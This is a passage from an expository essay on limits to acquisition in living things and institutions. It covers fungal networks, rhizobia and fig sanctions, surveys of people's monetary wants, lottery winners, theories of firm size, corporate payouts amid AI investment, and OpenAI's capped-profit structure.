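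Bisot and colleagues then cut the available phosphorus to about a third. The carbon in each square millimetre of network fell by about half, but the network spread at almost the same speed.

A short calculation shows why an exchange rate would have this effect. Suppose that the network covers new ground of area A every hour and eventually takes up all the phosphorus there. If the gel has depth d and phosphorus concentration P, the fungus delivers PdA of phosphorus per hour. At an exchange rate κ, it gets κPdA of carbon. Half of that goes into the network, so the carbon per unit of area is

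ρ_C = ½κPd.

With less phosphorus in the ground, the fungus receives less carbon in exchange and can build less. The formula predicts that a third of the phosphorus would support a third of the density. The recorded density fell only by half, which agrees reasonably well with the prediction, since the formula describes a stage that networks reach after about eight days and the recordings covered at most five.

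The exchange rate also helps explain why fungal networks that spread fast tend to be sparse. Their threads are thicker, presumably because they have to move material further. A thread twice as thick needs four times the carbon per millimetre but has only twice the absorbing surface, so with a given supply of carbon, a fungus can build a faster network only by making it less dense.

The two studies may not conflict, because they measured density differently. Changing the kind of root made no substantial difference to the length of thread per unit of area in 2025, but it did affect the amount of carbon in 2026, which also rises if threads get thicker or the fungus makes more spores. The phosphorus result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the fungus alone determines density. It is more likely that fusion makes the network level off by itself, and that the plant and the supply of phosphorus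 affect the density it reaches.

### Is a sparse network a modest one?

A serious objection to calling any of this restraint is that low density might be a way of getting more resources overall, since a sparse network can cover more ground. With the same length of thread, a network ten times as dense would cover only a tenth of the area.

Oyarte Galvez and colleagues hold roughly this view themselves. Threads use up the phosphorus around them, so a second thread beside the first has little left to absorb. In their model, a network that spreads faster at a given density grows beyond the soil it has depleted and gets more phosphorus for the carbon it uses. In later simulations by Bisot and colleagues, this depends on the soil. Slow, dense networks collect more phosphorus where it is plentiful, and fast, sparse ones collect more where it is scarce.

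The total amount of thread shows no sign of levelling off either. If we treat the network as a half-disc whose edge advances 0.28 millimetres per hour, with 1 millimetre of thread per square millimetre, it contains about 0.3 metres of thread after 50 hours, 1.2 metres after 100 hours and 2.8 metres after 150 hours. The wall of the dish ends this expansion, but nothing in the two growth equations would.

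So the objection seems right about the network as a whole. The fungus stops adding thread where more would bring in too little to be worth the carbon, but it keeps growing where it would bring in more, so local restraint serves overall expansion. This isn't evidence that the fungus limits how much it takes in overall. It does show that a system without central control can stop at a sensible point locally, because a tip only has to fuse with whatever thread it hits.

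### Soybeans and the bacteria that stop helping

Enforced restraint is easier to demonstrate, because an experimenter can make one partner cheat and see what the other does. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, which takes energy they could otherwise put into multiplying.

Biologists nearly stopped rhizobia from fixing nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen in the air around soybean roots with argon. Only traces of nitrogen remained, and they estimated that the bacteria fixed about 1% of the usual amount. They ran the experiment on whole plants, on half of a plant's roots, and on single nodules, always comparing them with roots in normal air. At all three scales, rhizobia that fixed almost no nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that fixed it normally.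 Both groups were the same strain, so a difference between strains can't explain the result.

The plant seems to do this by cutting off oxygen. Legumes control how much oxygen enters a nodule, and within 48 hours the nodules in argon had less oxygen inside and let less in. A shortage of nitrogen for the bacteria's own growth is a less likely explanation, because the experimenters calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers during the ten days of the single-nodule test.

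Plants could also favour good bacteria by forming more nodules with them. A 2020 review, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, separates this selection from sanctions and describes the evidence for active penalties as less clear. The single-nodule test helps distinguish the two because the nodules already existed when the gas changed. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating in another legume with argon, with mutant bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen, and with fertilizer that made the bacteria's help unnecessary. They found that the plant suppresses the functions that support the partnership and switches on its defences.

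These experiments show that sanctions penalize rhizobia that cheat, but nobody removed the sanctions and followed the bacteria for many generations to see what they would do without them. Sanctioned bacteria don't start helping again. The penalty restrains rhizobia only through selection, by leaving cheaters with fewer descendants.

Selection of this kind doesn't eliminate cheaters, perhaps partly because a plant can't always single them out. A cheater that shares a nodule with a strain that fixes nitrogen may escape part of the penalty (Jandér, Herre and Simms 2012). A 2007 conference abstract, *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, reports that shared nodules are common in wild lupines and that soybeans only partially sanction nodules with intermediate rates of fixation, which a mixed nodule would have.

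### Yuccas that drop their flowers

Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. A moth that lays more eggs can have more offspring, but the plant then loses more seeds. A yucca has far more flowers than it can turn into fruit and drops most of them. If it drops the flowers that hold the most eggs, the larvae in them die. Segraves (2003) cites Pellmyr and Huth (1994), among others, as showing that dropping these flowers keeps moths from laying so many eggs that the larvae destroy all the seeds.

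In one pair of moth and yucca species, 95.5% of moth eggs died because the plant dropped the flower, according to *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms*. But this share didn't rise where flowers held more eggs. If every moth loses 95.5% of her eggs however many she lays, a moth that lays 100 has 4.5 surviving offspring on average, and one that lays 200 has 9. Such high mortality would keep the moth population down but would still reward moths for laying more eggs. To restrain them, the plant has to be more likely to drop a flower because a moth has laid too many eggs in it.

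The plant may respond to damage inside the flower, since moths wound the young seeds when they lay eggs. *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers* tested this by imitating the damage with up to 24 artificial wounds per flower, and found no significant effect on which flowers the plant kept. But the fruits from wounded flowers had no more damaged seeds than the others, so the treatment probably failed and the result provides little evidence about the sanction.

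Some yucca moths have stopped pollinating. Marr, Brock and Pellmyr (2001), in *Coexistence of mutualists and antagonists*, describe cheater species whose larvae eat yucca seeds but which rely on other moths to pollinate the flowers. According to *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion*, at least one such species avoids the sanction by laying its eggs in fruits, usually more than two weeks after pollination, when the plant no longer drops them.

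The pollinating moths also show some restraint by laying fewer eggs in flowers that already contain eggs. This behaviour is built in, but we would expect it to evolve if plants drop overloaded flowers. It might also have evolved because larvae in a crowded fruit compete for seeds.

### Figs with strong and weak sanctions

Figs come closer to a removal test, because some species impose much weaker sanctions than others. A female fig wasp enters a fig, pollinates the flowers inside, lays her eggs in some of them and dies. Each flower can produce a seed or a wasp. In some wasp species, the female collects pollen beforehand, stores it in special pockets and places it on the flowers, which takes 2 to 5% of her time in the fig. In others, pollen sticks to her body.

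Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied six fig species in Panama. They produced wasps without pollen by removing the male flowers from ripening figs before the females emerged. Then they put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each experimental fig and counted her offspring.

All four fig species with active pollinators imposed sanctions. The trees dropped unpollinated figs more often than pollinated ones, which killed every larva inside, and fewer wasps developed in the unpollinated figs that remained. In *Ficus citrifolia*, an unpollinated fig was only 2.8% as likely to mature as a pollinated one, and those that matured produced 4.9% as many wasps. A pollen-free wasp therefore had about 0.14% of the normal number of offspring. In *Ficus popenoei*, the figure was 67%. The two passively pollinated species imposed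 no detectable sanctions.

Jandér and Herre also examined thousands of wild wasps to see how many arrived without pollen. The table gives the results for the species with active pollinators. Its fourth column gives a rough estimate of how much an average pollen-free wasp would lose if sharing a fig with other wasps, which would pollinate it for her, protected her completely. The estimate is the loss to a lone wasp multiplied by the share of wasps that are alone.

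| Fig species | Offspring of a lone pollen-free wasp, compared with a lone pollinator | Wasps that are alone in their fig | Average loss if company protects fully | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. popenoei* | 67% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 44% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | 16% | 24% | 20% | 0.3% |
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.14% | 52% | 52% | 0.3% |

Pollen-free wasps are most common where sanctions are weakest. The correlation is very strong (−0.996 on a logarithmic scale), but it is based on four species, and much of the pattern comes from *F. popenoei*. It is also unclear whether weak sanctions lead to more pollen-free wasps or the reverse, and whether wasps inherit the tendency to arrive without pollen. If they don't, sanctions can't keep that tendency rare through selection.

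Even in *F. popenoei*, 95% of wasps carry pollen. If sharing a fig with other wasps really does protect cheaters there, a wasp that skipped pollination would lose only about 2% of her offspring on average, while pollinating takes 2 to 5% of her time. Time and offspring can't be compared directly, but the sanction hardly looks strong enough to explain why nearly all of these wasps still pollinate. Perhaps sharing a fig protects cheaters less than the calculation assumes, or perhaps pollinating is an innate behavior that has persisted even though much of the selection pressure for it is gone.

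Jandér and Herre examined 2,151 wasps from passively pollinated figs and found none without pollen. These wasps can't easily avoid carrying pollen, so the result provides no evidence about whether wasps show restraint without sanctions. They belong with the systems that are unable to take more.

Fig trees can penalize wasps that don't pollinate without having a mechanism specifically for that purpose. Plants in general drop unpollinated flowers, and a tree that sends its resources to the figs with the most seeds and wasps will penalize these cheaters as a side effect.

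### From the dish to the forest

The fig experiments took place on wild trees, but the fungal measurements were made in dishes that leave out most of what surrounds a root. The carrot root has no leaves and lives on sugar in the gel, so it never has to make the carbon it gives the fungus. The dish is sterile and nearly flat, and usually contains one root and one fungus. Bisot and colleagues acknowledge that their exchange rate may not hold in nature, where microbes on the threads help take up nutrients and fungi also provide plants with water, nitrogen and protection from disease.

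In soil, each plant usually has several fungi, and a fungus can connect several plants. *Temporal tracking of quantum-dot apatite across in vitro mycorrhizal networks* (van't Padje, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler version, in which one fungus connected two carrot roots of different ages. The researchers tracked phosphorus by tagging it with fluorescent particles, and found that the younger root's need for phosphorus affected both how much went to each root and how much the fungus stored. A fungus with a choice of partners may therefore behave differently from one with a single root, and so may a plant with a choice of fungi.

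The trees in a forest might all grow better without their fungal partners. Franklin, Näsholm and colleagues (2014), in *Forests trapped in nitrogen limitation*, modelled northern forests, where a different group of fungi supplies trees with nitrogen. Each tree in the model gives more carbon to fungi that return more nitrogen for it, so fungi compete for carbon. When soil nitrogen is scarce, the fungi keep a larger share of what they take up for their own growth, which agrees with field experiments. A single tree that gave up its fungi would do worse, because the fungi have already depleted the soil to a level where bare roots find almost nothing.

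The model treats all trees as identical and all fungi as identical, and Franklin and colleagues adjusted its unknown values to match measured growth. But it shows how a limit that works between two partners can fail to protect a population. Each tree can penalize a fungus that returns less nitrogen than its competitors, but it can't penalize all the fungi for returning too little.

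## Surveys of how much people, business owners and officials want

Nobody can ask a fungus how much phosphorus would be enough, but researchers can ask people how much money would be. Introductory economics textbooks usually assume that no amount would do. They teach that goods are scarce because human wants are unlimited and resources are not, though the psychologist Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, complains that they give almost no evidence for it. (Scarcity doesn't need unlimited wants anyway. It only needs people to want more, between them, than there is.)

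### Money for an ideal life

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their perfect life and how much money it would include. Participants answered by choosing one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes started at $10,000, and each was ten times the one before, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

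The survey used a lottery to keep effort and risk from affecting people's answers. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that people who think about a fortune may also think about the long hours, risky investments or even crimes it would take to get one. Someone who named a small sum might then want more, but not enough to do those things. A prize takes no work, and participants knew that every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so they had no reason to pick a small prize as the safer bet. In terms of the stopping rule, the lottery removes the cost of another dollar and leaves only the benefit.

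Fewer than a quarter of the participants chose the $100 billion prize. In 86% of countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The share choosing $100 billion ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia. It was higher among younger people and city dwellers, and in countries where people accept inequality more readily, but it didn't depend on how developed a country's economy was.

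*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell until very few people chose $1 billion, and rose again at $100 billion. This looks more like two groups of people than one group with a range of appetites. However, $100 billion was the highest option, so people who wanted more would also have chosen it.

It is a little puzzling that anyone chose less than the maximum, because a person who needs $10 million could take $100 billion and give the rest away. Some participants may have thought a huge fortune would spoil their lives, in which case they have something like a set point for money. More likely, they took the question literally and named the amount an ideal life would require. If so, the answers show how much people consider enough, but not that they would turn down more.

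Choosing the top prize of $100 billion doesn't prove that someone's wants are unlimited either. They might want the money for a goal that takes billions of dollars but still a finite amount, such as ending hunger in a large country. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems. But most of them still planned to spend it on themselves, and they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did.

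Bain and Bongiorno suggest that limits on wealth and growth may suit human aspirations better than people commonly believe. But even limited wants can far exceed what people could satisfy together. If all 8 billion people had $10 million each, the total would be $80 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year.

### Whether wants grow with means

A more basic objection is that people who got their ideal sum would start wanting more. According to Bain, economists who responded to the survey raised this objection and cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin.

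Easterlin (2001), in *Income and Happiness*, proposes that material aspirations rise roughly in proportion to income over a person's life. A raise makes people feel better off at first, but their aspirations then rise too, leaving them about as satisfied as before. He compares this to an experiment in which people toss rings at a peg from a distance they choose, and move back as they get better.

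Easterlin's evidence comes from a series of American surveys. Interviewers showed people a list of about 25 things and asked which were part of "the good life – the life you'd like to have", and which they already had. Ten were consumer goods, such as a home, a second car, a swimming pool and really nice clothes. Easterlin grouped people by birth years and education, and compared each group's answers in 1978 and 1994.

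| Born | Schooling | Rise in number of goods wanted | Rise in number of goods owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | More than 12 years | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1950–64 | 12 years or less | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1935–49 | More than 12 years | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1935–49 | 12 years or less | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Wants rose in every group. Possessions rose slightly faster than wants in the younger generation but fell behind them in the older one. Wants may have risen because having more makes people want more, or because people's needs changed as they got older. People in their thirties, for example, often have children and a use for a second car, whatever they earn. Income was only weakly related to wants. The strongest correlation Easterlin reports between income and the number of goods wanted is 0.14, so income accounted for at most about 2% of the variation.

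In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same surveys, using all 11,865 participants. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain adds that only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. He also criticizes Easterlin for selecting particular age groups and for using education in place of income. Using education seems defensible, because people move between income groups over the years, while their education mostly stays the same.

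The list of ten goods is a problem for both Easterlin's results and the reanalysis. Someone who owns everything on it but wants a yacht counts as having no unfulfilled wants, so the true share of satisfied people is probably below a third. Bain says that reviewers treated the short list as a fatal flaw in the reanalysis, though it hadn't stopped journals from publishing Easterlin's results. He may be right that this is a double standard, but the short list still limits the reanalysis.

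The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Easterlin's theory is about what happens to people as they get richer, while the finding about higher incomes compares richer and poorer people. His theory allows richer people to be closer to having what they want at any given time. Plagnol and Easterlin (2008), in *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, report that better-educated Americans want slightly more goods than others but come closer to having them all. They also report that recent generations own more than earlier ones did at the same age but fall further short of what they want.

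The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that everybody always wants more of these goods. It can't show whether a satisfied person's wants will stay the same, because the surveys interviewed different people each time. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people through a large rise in income.

People's wants may also be a poor guide to what benefits them. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no level of income beyond which reported well-being stops rising. The relationship is roughly

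W = a + b ln y,

where W is well-being, y is income, and a and b are constants. Doubling an income of $20,000 therefore adds as much well-being as doubling one of $200,000. An extra dollar adds about b/y, which shrinks as income grows but never reaches zero.

If people's wants followed this curve, everyone should have chosen the $100 billion prize. But because money takes effort to get, they would still stop earning once the gain from another dollar, b/y, was no longer worth that effort. So people can stop acquiring money even if they would always prefer to have more. The lottery answers suggest that many people don't think their own wants follow this curve. But surveys of income and well-being probably include few people with tens of millions of dollars, so the curve could flatten out at that level without anyone noticing.

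### Owners who plan to stay small

Americans who start a business typically want to keep it small. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses a survey that screened 31,845 people and found 1,214 who were setting up a business but not yet running it. Interviewers asked them whether they wanted the business to be "as large as possible" or a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. Only 24.3% chose "as large as possible". The median founder expected to have four employees after five years.

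The founders answered before they had run the business, so failure to grow can't have lowered their ambitions. They may still have adjusted their wants to what they thought they could achieve. The choice between two statements was also crude, because neither described someone who wanted 50 employees and no more.

The founders could give up to two reasons for starting the business. Half (50.5%) gave non-financial reasons, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. A good business idea or a new product was a reason for 40.6%, and income was a reason for 34.1%. Only 3.8% said they lacked other job options.

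There is some evidence that owners stay small because a larger firm would take away the freedom they wanted, but the effect is small. Hurst and Pugsley estimate that about 24% of founders with non-financial reasons but no new idea or product wanted the largest possible business, compared with 32% of those with an idea or product but no non-financial reasons. Even in the second group, about two-thirds wanted to stay small.

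Hurst and Pugsley's other explanation, which may matter more, is that many small businesses belong to plumbers, dentists, beauticians and others whose work depends on their own skill. A dental practice with 100 dentists may have little advantage over one with two, so the owner gives up little by staying small.

Owners' earnings are some evidence that they mean what they say about independence. *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2015) cites research showing that the median small business owner earns less than she would have earned as an employee. Underreporting explains part of this gap. Self-employed people underreport their income to surveys by about 25%, so an owner who reports $60,000 may earn $80,000. Correcting for this seems to shrink the gap but not close it.

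The size of a business is weaker evidence of what its owner wants. Four years after the first interviews, nearly all of the surviving businesses had at most one employee, whatever the founder's reasons for starting. Some founders presumably had the size they wanted, while others wanted to grow but couldn't or hadn't yet.

### Officials and their departments

A larger budget can bring officials more staff and influence, even though they don't keep the money. In 1971, the economist William Niskanen published a theory that officials therefore try to make their budgets as large as possible.

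Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, compared the spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the US federal civil service. The officials wanted less spending than the public did in most broad categories, including some that their own departments handled.

This is evidence against the idea that officials are greedier than other people, but they could still want their budgets to grow. If the public wants to spend 10% more on parks and the official in charge of parks wants 5% more, she wants a smaller increase than the public does, but still an increase. Officials may also ask for less because they know better than the public where extra money would be wasted, or because they don't want to look greedy. A stricter test is what an agency does with money left over at the end of the year, since a modest answer to a questionnaire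 doesn't reduce anyone's budget.

### What lottery winners do

Real lotteries come close to the situation Bain and Bongiorno asked people to imagine. Chance decides who wins, so researchers can compare winners with similar players who won less or nothing, and any later difference in earnings should come from the prize.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied Swedish lottery players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*. Winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower, but the reduction was modest. Using a model of lifetime earnings, they estimate that each dollar won at age 20 reduces a person's later earnings by about 17 cents. At age 60, when fewer working years remain, the reduction is about 4 cents.

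Someone who works only to reach a fixed lifetime sum would respond to a $100,000 prize by earning $100,000 less. Someone who cares only about money wouldn't cut their earnings at all. The Swedish winners were between the two, but much closer to the second. Most of them evidently had uses for extra money, and took the prize mainly as an addition to their earnings.

An early version of the study, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (2013), covered roughly 2.5 million players and found no sign that earnings fell disproportionately after larger prizes. If many people had the same target, we would expect earnings to drop suddenly once prizes were large enough to reach it. But if targets varied, people would reach them at different prize sizes, and average earnings could still fall smoothly.

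These results conflict with the survey answers less than they might seem to. Someone whose ideal life takes $10 million is still 99% short of it after winning $100,000, so she still has reason to keep earning. People also work for company, for status or out of habit, so a winner who stays in her job may already have all the money she wants. To test the stated limits directly, researchers would have to study people who won more than the sum they had named beforehand.

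### How a minority can end up with most of the wealth

Even if most people want only a limited amount, this may do little to limit total accumulation. Suppose that 100 people each own $1 million, which earns 5% a year. Eighty want no more, so they spend the return. The other twenty want as much as possible, so they reinvest it. The twenty will own 52% of the wealth after 30 years, 74% after 50 years and 97% after 100 years.

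Real fortunes don't grow this steadily, because of taxes, bad investments and spending by heirs. But a survey counts each person equally, while the amount of wealth in a society depends much more on the people who keep accumulating it. Employment is similarly concentrated in a minority of firms. Hurst and Pugsley found that in 2007, 90% of American firms with paid employees had fewer than 20 of them, and together these firms accounted for only about 20% of employment.

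## Firms: company accounts, charters and the limits of size

Many small business owners don't want to grow. Large companies must stop expanding for other reasons, since their shareholders mostly want more money and their managers often want a bigger company to run. Yet even the largest firms buy much of what they use from other firms, and many pay a large part of their profits to shareholders instead of spending it on growth.

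### Why there isn't one big firm

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, starts from the costs of using a market. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A bakery that hired a baker separately for each batch of bread would spend much of the day bargaining. If it employs the baker instead, it replaces all those contracts with a single one in which the baker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

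A firm can save money by organizing work itself, but Coase argues that one big firm doesn't produce everything because organizing gets more expensive as a firm grows. The cost of managing each additional transaction may rise, and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Staff may also ask for more pay to make up for the other advantages of working at a small firm. So a firm should expand until organizing one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

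Suppose a bakery spends $5,000 a year finding flour suppliers and negotiating with them. It could avoid this cost by buying a mill, but the owner knows little about milling and would spend $8,000 a year more than the miller does to run it, so buying flour is cheaper. If better software reduced that disadvantage to $3,000, the bakery should buy the mill, unless the software also reduced the cost of dealing with suppliers to $2,000. Coase makes this point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which of the two costs it reduced more.

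This applies the same stopping rule to transactions. It is hard to test because company accounts don't record the cost of organizing one more transaction, and an economist can say that the costs must balance at whatever size a firm has. The theory is more useful for predicting whether a firm will grow or shrink when one of the costs changes.

It also limits only what a firm does for itself. The bakery without a mill can still open bakeries in other towns, and if it runs out of profitable towns, it can still accumulate money in the bank.

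### Control lost between layers

A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm eventually needs managers of managers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argues that some control is lost at each layer and the losses compound. If each layer passes on 90% of the instructions it receives, 81% get through two layers and 53% get through six.

A simplified version of the model shows how this can stop a firm from growing. Suppose everyone earns the same and every manager supervises five people. A worker who carried out the top manager's plans perfectly would produce 2.5 times their pay, and a worker who receives 53% of the instructions produces 53% as much. The table lists output and profit in units of one person's yearly pay.

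| Layers | Production workers | All staff | Instructions that arrive | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 781 | 66% | 1,025 | 244 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 59% | 4,613 | 707 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,531 | 53% | 20,759 | 1,228 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 97,656 | 48% | 93,417 | −4,239 |

The firm's profit is highest with six layers. A seventh would more than quadruple its output but turn the profit into a loss, because wages would grow even faster. The owner wants as much profit as possible and has no target size, but stops expanding the firm at about 20,000 people.

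However, the limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If each layer passed on 95% instead of 90%, the best number of layers would be thirteen, with 1.2 billion production workers, so control loss wouldn't limit any real firm. If managers could supervise ten people each, six layers would be enough for a million production workers. Walmart employs about two million people, so either little control is lost at each layer there or the work is easy to supervise.

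The way managers supervise may matter more than the number of layers in the hierarchy. In the model of Calvo and colleagues, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, but it may if they can. Employees who know when they will be inspected can slack off the rest of the time. However, the model covers only lost effort. It leaves out messages that managers misunderstand as they pass them down, which employees at the bottom can't correct by working harder.

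### What managers do with spare cash

A firm that has reached its most profitable size still makes money every year. Its managers can give this money to the owners by paying dividends, which are regular payments on each share, or by buying back some of the firm's shares. They can instead keep the money and expand the firm anyway.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that managers tend to expand their firms. He defines free cash flow as the money left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, allowing for what investors could earn elsewhere. Paying this money out shrinks the resources managers control. Growth gives them more power, tends to raise their pay, and creates senior jobs for the people below them. A firm with plenty of cash also doesn't have to ask investors for money, so it avoids their questions.

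Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then people began to use less oil. The industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink, but in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in one business survey. They kept exploring, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent on finding and developing oil brought in future cash worth only 60 to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

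Then outsiders began trying to take over the companies. Several merged, and others restructured to deter them by borrowing heavily, cutting exploration and paying out large sums. Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back between 25% and 53% of their shares, though Arco had not faced a takeover bid, and their shareholders gained 20 to 35% of the companies' market value. Jensen thinks debt restrains managers better than dividends do, because a board can cut a dividend, but unpaid lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court.

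The oil companies come close to a removal test in which the limit was first removed and then restored. Abundant cash freed managers from asking investors for money, and they spent more than was profitable. The threat of takeover restored the limit, and they cut back. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Some of it consists of falls in share prices when oil companies announced more exploration, which reflect investors' expectations rather than the results of the drilling. Jensen also concedes that bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry, spoiled some of the acquisitions.

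A cleaner test gave a different result. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, at dates that had little to do with how any one firm was doing. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, compared firms before and after these laws. The protected managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. They paid workers more, and productivity and profits fell. They seem to have used their freedom to avoid trouble rather than to expand their firms.

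Both findings suggest that managers don't automatically do what is most profitable for the owners, but the findings point to different motives. Perhaps the difference is due to how much cash the firms had. The oil companies had a great deal, while the average firm protected by a takeover law did not, and managers may need both freedom and money to expand.

### What the accounts show

Large American companies pay out enormous sums. In the 12 months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025), the firms in the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading listed companies, spent $1.020 trillion on buybacks and $664.9 billion on dividends. Newer figures from the research firm Birinyi Associates appear in a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). They put buybacks in the first three quarters of 2026 at $825.4 billion, a record for that part of the year and 15% more than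 in 2025. (These are gross figures. Companies also issue new shares, many of them to employees, so the net amount is smaller.)

Companies in the phase of distributing cash dominate public markets by both value and earnings, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 paper on the research that followed Jensen's work.

A firm may pay out money to shareholders for at least three reasons: its managers are content with its size, its owners would punish them for keeping the money, or it has run out of projects worth funding. The accounts show the payment but not the reason, so a payout alone is not evidence that a firm is content with its size. The accounts also do not show whether shareholders reinvest the money elsewhere.

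The AI boom has tested one of these explanations by giving the largest technology firms something new to spend on. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to invest roughly $500 billion between them that year, about half of what the whole S&P 500 had recently been spending on buybacks. Alphabet and Meta reduced their buybacks as their AI spending rose. 金融界 reports that over the past year the big cloud companies went from buying back more shares than they issued to issuing more than they bought back. In the third quarter of 2026, investment by American companies exceeded dividends and buybacks combined for the first time since 2021.

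If these firms had been paying out money because they were satisfied with their size, a new opportunity shouldn't have changed much. They seem to have been short of attractive projects. Their owners may still have had influence before, since a manager under pressure from shareholders would also invest more when better projects turned up. Heavy investment doesn't show that the new projects are profitable, since Jensen's oil companies were investing heavily too. Investors are divided about whether today's data centres will pay for themselves.

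Other firms have more money than they can use because of this investment. The Business Index's *Nvidia Is Turning Big Tech's AI Spending Spree Into a Record* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips for the data centres, announced a $150 billion buyback in September 2026. Technology companies became the largest source of buybacks worldwide in the second quarter, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026). The sector as a whole was therefore paying out more while some of its largest members were holding on to their cash, and the sector's total would not have shown this change.

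### Cooperatives and foundations

Some firms have limits in their founding documents. In a worker cooperative, the employees own the firm and usually have one vote each, and outside investors get a limited return or none. The economist Benjamin Ward argued in 1958 that such a firm would stay smaller than an ordinary one because its members care about income per person rather than total profit.

Suppose a workshop with L people earns 200√L thousand dollars a year and has fixed costs of $400,000. An ordinary owner who pays wages of $20,000 makes the most profit, $100,000, with 25 workers. A cooperative that divides its earnings equally does best with 16 members, who get $25,000 each. With 25 members, they would get $24,000 each. The extra nine people would each bring in more than the going wage on average, but they would reduce everyone else's share, so the members have a reason not to admit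 them.

Real cooperatives don't follow this theory very closely. It predicts that they will cut members when the price of their product rises, because fixed costs then matter less and a smaller group can earn more per member. Research mostly finds that they adjust pay and keep the jobs. Members can also avoid the limit by hiring employees who have no share in the firm. Mondragon, a group of Basque cooperatives, has around 70,000 workers, and many of those in its foreign subsidiaries aren't members.

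Foundation-owned companies belong wholly or partly to a charitable body that can't freely sell its stake. This form of ownership affects who gets the profits more than how large the company becomes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, which was for a time the most valuable company in Europe. The requirement to keep control can still slow growth, because issuing new shares dilutes the foundation's stake.

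The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the shares in Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, which limited how many new shares the company could issue. In 2007, when this limit stood in the way of a large acquisition, the foundation changed the charter so that it needed to own only a quarter of the shares, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue enough new shares to help pay for its part of Scottish & Newcastle, a British brewer, the following year.

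### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went through something similar on a larger scale. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion, but later said it had received less than $140 million in cash donations. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a nonprofit-controlled company that could take money from investors.

The announcement, also titled *OpenAI LP*, said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. So OpenAI invented one, the "capped-profit" company. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later ones. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. If OpenAI succeeded in building AI that could do most human work, it expected this excess to be far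 larger than what it owed to investors and employees.

The announcement also included rules that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and that those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

A cap of this kind makes the investors' goal satiable, at least for this one investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and would then have nothing more to gain from it. But OpenAI could still grow without limit, since the nonprofit would collect the rest. And because the cap is 100 times the original investment, an investor would behave almost exactly as if there were no cap until the company was already huge.

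*The Economist* reported in 2023, before the cap was removed, that it was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would reach 619 times after ten years.

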